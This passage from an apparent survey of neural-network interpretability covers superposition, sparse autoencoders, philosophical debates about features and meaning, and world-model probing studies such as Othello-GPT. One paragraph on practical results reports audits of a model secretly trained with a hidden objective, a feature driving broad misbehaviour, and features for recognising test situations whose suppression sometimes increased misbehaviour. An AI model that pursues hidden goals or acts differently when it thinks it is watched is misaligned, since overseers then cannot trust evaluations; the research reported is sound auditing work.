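When one feature is active, the threshold at zero removes both false readings and the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two are active, it recovers each at only half its value. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the network gives the same output as when none are.

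Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present at strength 1 with probability *p*, independently of the others. A network without superposition could give two features perpendicular directions and always guess the average for the third, with an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). The 120-degree arrangement has a squared error of 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3. At *p* = 0.01, the error with superposition is about 1/65 of the error without it.

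Elhage and colleagues found this behaviour in the networks they trained. In one design, the network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When features were usually present, it represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature gives its neighbours a false reading of about +0.31. A threshold at zero doesn't remove this positive reading, but negative constants in **b** can.

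Networks can also compute with features in superposition. A network normally needs two neurons to calculate the absolute value of each feature, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons would handle 20 features. Elhage and colleagues gave a 40-neuron network 100 features. When the features were rare enough, the network used polysemantic neurons to approximate the absolute values of more than 20.

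A space with thousands of dimensions has far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if later layers must be able to read each feature with a weighted sum. But capacity also depends on how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that if a fixed share of all features is active at any time, capacity grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

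The experimenters wrote the list of features **x** themselves and made its entries independent and rare. Their results show what a network does if its data consist of many separate, rare properties, but not that text or photographs consist of such properties. Elhage and colleagues do point to indirect evidence that they do, such as the larger share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1's later layers, where features are presumably rarer.

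### Are concepts directions?

Two assumptions make superposition useful for interpreting real models. One is that activations break down into features that a person can understand separately. The other, the *linear representation hypothesis*, is that a network represents each feature as a direction. There is good reason to expect this, because a neuron computes a weighted sum of the layer below and can therefore detect a direction in a single step, while most other arrangements would take several.

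Psychologists used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 1976 for the idea that people picture numbers along an imaginary line, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). In machine learning, the phrase spread after Elhage's paper, and the number of new papers using it rose from two in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) found that researchers meant at least three things when they said that a model represents a concept linearly. They could mean that the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", that a linear probe can read the concept, or that adding a vector can change the concept and leave others alone. The paper proved that these three properties are connected at the last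 step of a language model, if a concept is defined as anything that can vary in isolation, as the language of a text can vary without its meaning changing.

Park and colleagues then tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, using pairs of words that differ in one respect. For all of them except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences within pairs lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. When they added enough of the male-to-female direction to the model's state after "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

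Park and colleagues also tried to find out which concepts are perpendicular, but the evidence for this is weaker. A model's predictions depend only on products between a vector for the context and a vector for each possible word. Stretching or skewing the word vectors changes the angles between concepts, but adjusting the context vectors to compensate leaves every prediction the same, so training on predictions does not determine those angles. They chose a way of measuring angles that should make independent concepts perpendicular, and found that most were. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't, and random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. This objection does not affect the finding about word pairs, which did better than a random comparison.

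The hypothesis has a strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, and a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version looks false. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one in which a different kind of network uses onion-like layers to store an item's position in a sequence. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

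Defenders can reply that the circles fit the hypothesis, because whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, as Elhage and colleagues had already noted. A day's place on a circle has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, and each of these lies along a direction. But if defenders can redefine the feature after every counterexample, they are no longer making a prediction. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data before they test, and to say whether they claim that a linear probe can read the feature or that the model uses it. The hypothesis then becomes many smaller ones, some true and some false. In one study they cite, models represented the relation between countries and their capitals linearly, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives. The difference correlated with how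 often the two names appeared together in the training data.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a *sparse autoencoder* to search for features in superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the activations of the first.

Let **a** be the activations at one layer. The autoencoder computes a strength *fⱼ* ≥ 0 for each item in a large dictionary and rebuilds the activations as **â** = **b** + Σⱼ *fⱼ***d**ⱼ, where **d**ⱼ is the direction for item *j*. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

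L = ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σⱼ *fⱼ*

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active items, and the researcher sets its weight, λ. Without the penalty, a wide autoencoder could copy its input. The directions must also have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long, without changing the reconstruction.

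Each term rests on an assumption about how networks store concepts. The reconstruction term depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that activations are sums of fixed directions. It also weights everything in the activations by size, whether or not later layers use it, so it captures what Harding calls information but not what Harding calls use.

The penalty rests on the assumptions that only a few concepts are present at a time and that, among equally accurate descriptions, the one with the least total activity is correct. The second assumption is doubtful. Suppose a model represents blue and square by perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text mentions a blue square. An autoencoder with separate items for blue and square needs a strength of 1 for each, so its penalty is 2λ. One with a single item for blue squares, pointing halfway between the two directions, needs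 a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. Training will therefore favour the combined item if the dictionary has room for it, even though the model represents the two properties separately.

Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break down a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret. One was active on Arabic script, and turning it up made the model produce Arabic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Many features were active for the same concept in different languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. When they turned up a feature for the Golden Gate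 Bridge, the model wrote about the bridge constantly and described itself as the bridge.

### Which thing is the feature?

In 2024, the philosopher Iwan Williams criticised the use of "feature" for both vehicle and content. The papers above show both uses. In *Zoom In*, features are directions in a network, which makes them vehicles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they are properties of the input, some of which the network may fail to represent. In the work on sparse autoencoders, they are dictionary items, which are again vehicles, or at least candidate vehicles.

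The ambiguity matters when researchers count features. An autoencoder with 34 million features has that many because someone chose that size, so we can't infer from that number how many properties the model represents.

Elhage and colleagues knew that "feature" was hard to define. They rejected "any function of the input" as too broad, and "anything humans can understand" as too narrow, since a network that predicts protein shapes might use a chemical property nobody has thought of. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own, and warned against fixing a definition too early. A young field can reasonably leave the definition open, but its researchers can still say, each time they use the word, whether they mean the direction or the property.

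### Is there one true set of features?

When Bricken and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 512 items to over 131,000, items split into narrower ones. For example, an item that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three. Researchers call this *feature splitting* and often treat it as a problem. Williams and colleagues argue that it is a problem only if a network has a single correct set of features. They see that assumption in the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", as Lee Sharkey and colleagues put it in a 2025 review of open problems, using a metaphor that goes back to Plato. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for a given purpose.

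The analogy explains some cases of splitting better than others. Three kinds of base64 text fit inside the general kind as cells fit inside an organ, and both descriptions can be right. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod discusses failures that fit the analogy less well. In *feature absorption*, if a dictionary has an item for the name "Lily", using it alone lowers the penalty, so the item for women's names may turn into one for women's names other than "Lily". The penalty causes this gap, and no researcher's purpose would justify it.

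Grindrod also describes work by Leask and colleagues, who found that small autoencoders lack features that would improve them, while larger ones contain features that break down into those of smaller ones. They concluded that there is no privileged set of features for autoencoders to find. Grindrod regards this as preliminary because it rests on two autoencoders.

Some evidence also supports the idea of a natural set of features. Bricken and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on different language models produced mostly similar dictionary items, which resembled each other more than they resembled their own model's neurons. This suggests that the items are more than an accident of one training run. However, two autoencoders with the same sparsity penalty may also share the distortions it causes. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, tries to reduce these distortions by making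 the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations on its own, so that general items survive beside specific ones. This design reduces absorption, which at least shows that some dictionaries are better than others.

Elhage and colleagues also had a practical reason for wanting the full list. They hoped that researchers who could enumerate every feature might one day show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. Feature splitting is less of a problem for this plan than it may seem, because the argument needs only one complete dictionary, even if others exist. Anything that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, or that is hidden in a badly labelled feature, does threaten the plan.

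### From features to concepts

Even if a sparse autoencoder's dictionary were complete, its items would not necessarily be the model's concepts. Grindrod compares the autoencoder's success to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and one could rebuild many words from a stock of columns, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings. Unlike the columns, however, dictionary items are often interpretable.

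Grindrod examined the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth" from *Moby Dick*. The four clearly active items from Bricken and colleagues' dictionary were for forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs of physical action. Even in this case, which he chose because it was unusually clean, the first item conveys most of the word's meaning, while the second concerns spelling or grammar. The fourth item's label also seems wrong, since the item appears to respond to verbs that go with parts of the body. A language model wrote the detailed descriptions, so they are hypotheses like any other label.

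Grindrod reports a further difficulty raised by Chalmers, which is that some features seem to concern the model's own behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found several related to sycophancy, including one for "sycophantic praise". Such a feature could be part of a concept of flattery or part of a disposition to flatter. One might test this by giving the model a story in which a courtier flatters a king and asking it to criticise the courtier. The feature should be active if it belongs to the concept, but not if it belongs only to the disposition. Steering would also help, since turning up a concept should make the model talk about flattery, while turning up a disposition should make it flatter the user. Templeton and colleagues similarly warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

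The Golden Gate Bridge experiment shows why steering alone may not decide the matter. The steered model's output described the model as the bridge, whereas a strongly active concept of the bridge might be expected only to produce frequent mentions of it. Grindrod notes that researchers usually have to push a feature beyond its normal range to see an effect, and that the model sometimes then produces nonsense. Steering therefore shows that the feature has causal influence, but reveals less about its ordinary role.

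### Atomism and holism

A dictionary of features also suggests a theory of meaning. On a *compositional* view, the meaning of "king" consists of simpler meanings such as *male* and *royal*. On an *atomist* view, which Fodor defended for much of his career, each basic meaning is independent of all the others. *Holists* say that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words.

Grindrod rejects the compositional reading because items such as "references to air conditioning systems" are too specific to be building blocks, and because large dictionaries contain more items than the language model's vocabulary contains words. He also uses Fodor's objection about the meaning of "red". If that meaning consists of *colour* and another component, the other component should be a possible meaning on its own, but it could apply only to coloured things. Directions in a model can also be present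 to different degrees, and it is unclear what half the usual amount of *royal* in "king" would mean.

He thinks autoencoders encourage atomism, since they produce a flat list of separately labeled items with no stated relations between them. Elhage and colleagues come close to atomism when they describe features whose meaning is "not dependent on the value of other features", but their claim is weaker than Fodor's. The content of a cat direction might stay the same whether or not the dog direction is active, but still depend on there being a dog direction to contrast it with.

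Grindrod's own proposal is holist. Directions for similar things lie close together, so he treats both words and features as points in one network of similarities. One objection is that there is always another direction between any two, so the network would need infinitely many points. He answers that most directions have no meaning, and that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning.

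This shows that a holist can accept the autoencoder results, but not that holism is true. An atomist would also expect a model to put similar things close together, because that helps it generalise. Patel and Pavlick's colour experiment is a problem for a holist who thinks similarity is enough to fix meaning, since the similarities among colours did not determine which code stood for red. It is less of a problem for Grindrod, who describes how models capture the meanings of words, not how words connect to the world.

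### Practical results since 2025

Philosophical doubts about features would matter less if sparse autoencoders worked better than the alternatives, but two studies from 2025 found no consistent advantage. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. Probes that used autoencoder features sometimes beat ordinary ones, but not consistently. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, tested how well probes detected harmful intent in kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. Ordinary linear probes did better than those using autoencoders, and the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

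Steering gave a similar result at first. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues found that prompting a model controlled it better than any method that changed its activations, and that autoencoders did poorly even among those methods. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output, and found that few features do both. When they chose features by their effect on the output, autoencoders became competitive with methods that use labelled examples. Philosophers who distinguish the information a state carries from how the system uses it would have predicted that choosing by input alone could fail.

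Peng, Movva and colleagues offered a more general defence in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The disappointing tests started with a concept the researchers could already name and had examples of. A probe trained directly on those examples is hard to beat, but an autoencoder should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

Laboratories have increasingly used it in this way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers secretly trained a model to pursue an odd goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included autoencoders, and the team that could only converse with the model failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't be attributed to autoencoders alone. OpenAI researchers studied a model that misbehaved more widely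 after being trained on bad advice. They compared its active features before and after that training and found one, associated with toxic characters, that they could use to increase or reduce the misbehaviour. Anthropic looked for features that had become more active during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found some related to fake or suspicious situations. Suppressing them made the model less likely to say that it was being tested, and in some cases more likely to misbehave.

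Autoencoders have also become components of larger methods. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders use one dictionary for all the layers of a model, which avoids finding the same feature again at each layer. Researchers use them to trace how some items activate others. When a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an item for Texas activated before the model answered "Austin". The dictionary helps researchers form a hypothesis, which they can check by intervening on the model. It can do this even if it is not the only correct dictionary, as long as researchers have labelled its items correctly.

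## World models: from mental models to board games and maps

A complete dictionary of a network's features wouldn't show how the features relate to one another, just as a list of a city's streets doesn't show how the streets connect. Interpretability researchers who look for this larger structure inside networks call it a "world model". The phrase has roots in psychology and engineering, where it means different things.

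### Maps, simulators and modules

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Someone waiting to cross a road, for example, can work out what would happen if they stepped out now, without trying it. Neuroscientists later found something like a map, often called a cognitive map, in rats' brains. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971 that certain cells in the hippocampus are active when a rat is in a particular place. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues described "grid cells" in a neighbouring region, each of which is active when the rat is at any of a set of regularly spaced points.

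Engineers use "world model" for something they build deliberately. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to predict how a simulated environment would respond to actions, and another to choose the actions. People who build AI agents still use the term this way. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a world model predicts the consequences of an agent's actions so that the agent can plan or learn without acting in the real environment. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) divides a world model into a supply of tasks, a rule for how the environment changes and a rule for rewards. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that some web-browsing agents use a separate simulator of this kind to predict the results of their actions.

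The phrase "world model" therefore covers a map of how things are now, a simulator of what actions would do, and a module that someone builds separately. A network can have one without the others. For example, a network that simulates a city well might contain nothing that anyone could read as a map. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses "implicit world models" for those that arise, without anyone building them, because a network has to make good predictions. Interpretability researchers mostly look for these, and usually only for a map of the current state.

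### The charge of mimicry

Many researchers doubted that learning from text could produce even a map. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn what language means from its form alone. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages the islanders send each other. It could keep up small talk, but it would be useless when an islander asked how to fight off a bear with some sticks. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", by which they meant that the models produce plausible language without understanding it.

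This criticism combines a claim about meaning with a claim about mechanism. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested the claim about mechanism in *Emergent World Representations*. They describe it as the suspicion that models memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that does not reflect the process behind the text. If that is all a network has, researchers should find nothing inside it that tracks this process, and it should perform badly where the correlations no longer hold. Finding a world model would therefore count against the claim about mechanism. Bender and Koller could still deny that the network understands meaning, because they think meaning depends on what speakers intend to communicate.

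### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues chose the board game Othello because they wanted a world small enough to know completely. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained a network of the same design as GPT language models only to predict the next move in 20 million games, each written as a list of squares such as "C5". The moves were legal but otherwise random, and the training data contained no description of the board or the discs' colours.

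On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so for probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7% when reading from the network's best layer, against roughly 26% for the untrained network. If these more flexible probes had computed the board by themselves, a risk Hewitt and Liang raised with their control tasks, they should also have done well on the untrained network.

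To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They had to repeat the change at each layer because later layers partly restored the original disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for those boards, because none of them occurred in its training data.

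Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that this result came from the labels Li and colleagues had used. Linear probes trained to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes trained to tell whether it was black or white.

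Simple algebra explains the difference. Let *s* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then *c* = *st*, with +1 for black. Suppose a linear probe computes *as* + *bt* + *k* and classifies the disc as black when the result is positive and white when it is negative. The two black cases require *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0, and adding them gives *k* > 0. The two white cases require *a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0, which give *k* < 0. No such probe can meet all four conditions, even if the network represents both *s* and *t* perfectly as directions.

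Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" also made intervening much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and averaged 0.10 errors, as good as the older method. In the philosophers' terms, Li and colleagues had found a real vehicle but slightly misdescribed its content. The network represents discs relative to whoever is about to play, much as "left" describes a place relative to a speaker.

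The network's internal board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may use shortcuts that need less than the full board. Yet changing the internal board still changed the network's predictions in these positions. The network seems to have both a world model and the rough rules that sceptics had predicted. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later studied seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, so the result does not depend on one network.

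### A definition with a diagram

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) complain of heated arguments in which it is unclear what people disagree about. They propose a definition that covers only the present state of the world and leave the effects of actions for later. The definition refers to the world W, the data X, the network's activations Z, its output Y and the model M.

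```
X ──f₁──> Z ──f₂──> Y
↑         │
α         g
│         ↓
W ───φ──> M
```

The function α turns the world into data, as a camera does. The network computes activations from the data with f₁ and its output from the activations with f₂. The function φ simplifies the world into a model M, as a floor plan simplifies a room, and g reads the model off the activations. The activations contain M if reading the model off them gives the same result as simplifying the world directly, so that φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world. Real networks only need to satisfy this approximately.

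Without further restrictions, every network would pass, because a researcher could choose any g and define φ as whatever makes the equation true. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both functions to be simple. A simple g might be a linear probe or the value of a single neuron. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, a simple φ might be a judgement that people can easily make.

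They then add conditions that rule out uninteresting cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute M from the data. It is *emergent* if no such function can compute M from the output, because otherwise the task itself would have required it. It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. If h extracts that aspect, some function φ₂ must satisfy h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)), and the aspect must vary from case to case.

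Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative.

| Part of the definition | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|
| World W | The reviewers and their feelings |
| Data X | The text of the reviews |
| Activations Z | The activity of all the neurons |
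| Model M | The writer's sentiment |
| Simplification φ | A person labels the sentiment |
| Reading g | Take the value of one neuron |
| Output Y | The next character |
| Aspect of the output | Whether the continuation sounds positive |

The neuron meets the causal condition, because the network wrote positive text when the researchers fixed the neuron's value at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. The neuron also seems to be emergent, since the next character of a review is little evidence of what the writer feels.

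Whether the model counts as learned depends on how the data is represented. If X is a string of characters, reading one character, the counterpart of reading one neuron, reveals almost nothing. If X is a list of how often each word occurs, a weighted sum that gives "great" a higher weight than "broken" would do quite well. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recognise that it can be hard to say when a function on the data is as simple as a function on the activations, and they suggest checking whether a probe could also read the model from a random transformation of the data.

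Othello-GPT fits this definition well. A linear function of the moves can show which squares have discs, but not the discs' colours, because these depend on the order of play. The interventions provide the causal evidence. Perfect play alone would not be enough, since a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table without modelling the game in this sense.

Some evidence is also weak under the learned condition. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found that linear probes could recover the spatial relation almost perfectly. But a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above" in the prompt. Their steering experiments are better evidence because they test whether the model uses the directions for "above" or "left" when it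 writes.

### Where is Los Angeles?

Games have a definite state that researchers can write down. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked instead for a map of the real world in three sizes of Llama-2 model. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, including Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They also trained probes to predict dates, including the years in which 37,539 historical figures died.

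Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes with R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For places around the world, scores ranged from 0.88 on the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.91 on the largest. For the year of death, they ranged from 0.79 to 0.84. Scores for locations within New York City were much lower, at most 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients" of a world model, though not yet a model of causes and change.

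They also recognized that the map might be in the probe rather than the model. Suppose a language model has one direction for each country and none for position. A probe could still learn that places in Peru have one latitude and places in Norway another, and combine the country directions accordingly. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The largest model's error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. They called this weak evidence that the models have coordinates of their own, and acknowledged that directions for regions larger or smaller than countries could still explain it.

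Li, Viégas and Wattenberg instead questioned whether Gurnee and Tegmark had shown that the language models *learned* their linear model of geography, since counts of which words occur together already contain a rough one.

### What word vectors can do alone

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this doubt with static word vectors. A static word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near, and it is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets and trained the same kind of linear probe on the averages, without running the names through a network.

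These probes recovered the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. For the year of death they scored 0.42 to 0.57. Some of the words that help the probes are easy to interpret. Vectors for places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while vectors for places further west are closer to the names of American universities.

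Averaging the word vectors in a name cannot show which of several places or people the name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which summarise the words around links to each article. These closed most of the gap. The comparison below covers only the items that have such a vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
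|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors had two advantages. They came from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the place names, and a researcher had already matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model has to infer which place a name refers to. The article vectors match Pythia on R², but their typical error is twice as large.

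Barenholtz argues that most of Llama-2's advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average position of a place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a probe can score very well without any map of what lies inside each country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama-2, though it was just 0.06 for GloVe. When he left out a whole continent, every representation's predictions were worse than guessing the average.

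One of his own analyses is more favourable to the language model. He removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. He then removed what the static vectors could predict as well, which lowered these figures only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has some information about position within countries that a linear function of those vectors does not supply. Probes trained on the whole world may have missed much of it because their error depends far more on getting the country right.

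### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same control to claims about inner states. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a direction in 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain, such as a knife slicing into a finger, from descriptions of fear and other controls. They measured the separation as the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control sentence, where 0.5 is chance. The language models scored 0.91 to 1.00 on new sentences in the main set, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for averaged word vectors and 0.73 for a method that counted keywords. The word vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71 at separating pain from intense but pleasant experiences, which the language models could tell apart.

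For emotions, Barenholtz followed a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues, who had decoded a character's emotion from stories written under instructions not to name it. Their stories were not public, so he used 709 stories, covering twelve emotions, that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. Using static vectors, he identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Using directions built only from the vectors for words such as "sad", he identified it in 28% to 33%. Banning the emotion word doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary, because a story about grief contains words like "funeral" even if the word "grief" never appears.

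### What the control leaves open

The static vectors do contain information about the world. People write similar things about towns in Peru, partly because of where the towns are, so the towns have similar vectors. On a purely informational theory of content, the vectors might represent location. Barenholtz's result is best understood as showing that a probe can find such information even in static vectors. It supports the view that information counts as a representation only if the system also uses it.

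Barenholtz's control doesn't test whether a model uses the information it encodes, and he explicitly leaves out causal and behavioural evidence, such as experiments in which steering changes what a model does. Gurnee and Tegmark had some evidence of this kind for time. They found a neuron in Llama-2 that tracked release dates, fixed it at different values and asked the model when a famous song, film and book were written. In all three cases, changing the neuron's value could change the decade the model predicted.

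The control mostly doesn't undermine the Othello-GPT result. Nobody in these studies ran it on Othello, but it would probably fail to recover the full board. Averaging one vector per move discards the order of the moves, and filling the same squares in a different order can leave different colours on them. The average could show which squares were occupied but would often be wrong about whose discs they were. Even if a better summary of the moves could recover the board, it would not explain why changing the network's internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts.

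### Structural correspondence

Neither a high probe score nor a successful intervention shows that a network's states have the map-like structure that correspondence theories of content require. These theories require a relation R among the vehicles (the things that do the representing), a relation S among the things they stand for, and a mapping *m* from vehicles to those things, such that R(a, b) holds if and only if S(m(a), m(b)) holds. On a paper map, for example, R might be "is two centimetres from" and S "is one kilometre from".

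Such correspondences are too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members can mirror any structure if we can define the relations among its members however we like. Three pebbles can represent the distances between London, Paris and Rome if we define "far apart" for pebbles to match those distances. Nicholas Shea answers that the system must exploit the correspondence. The relations among its internal states have to affect its processing, and their match with relations in the world has to help explain why the system succeeds.

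Li, Viégas and Wattenberg solved the same triviality problem differently, by restricting g and φ to simple functions. Their causal condition resembles exploitation but is weaker, because it only requires the network to use the state that represents the world, not the relations between such states. The sentiment neuron passes their test even though its only structure is an order from negative to positive. Their definition also has no separate concept of error. If the activations give the wrong sentiment for one review, the equation holds less well, whereas Harding would ask whether the network had misrepresented that review.

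There is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses the state of individual squares. Li and colleagues also found that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares were arranged roughly like a grid, but they did not test whether the network uses that arrangement. Researchers came closer to testing this with a model of Manhattan.

### The streets of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on taxi journeys through a map of 4,580 intersections. Each journey consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and one from random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

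They argued that a model could get such results even with a bad map, and illustrated this with a version of the game Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. It would make errors only after many moves, when some columns are full.

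Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole sequences. They tested *compression* by checking whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Routes that reach different intersections should allow different continuations, and the *distinction* test measures how many of the real differences the network recovers.

| Training data | Legal next turns | Location found by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
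|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

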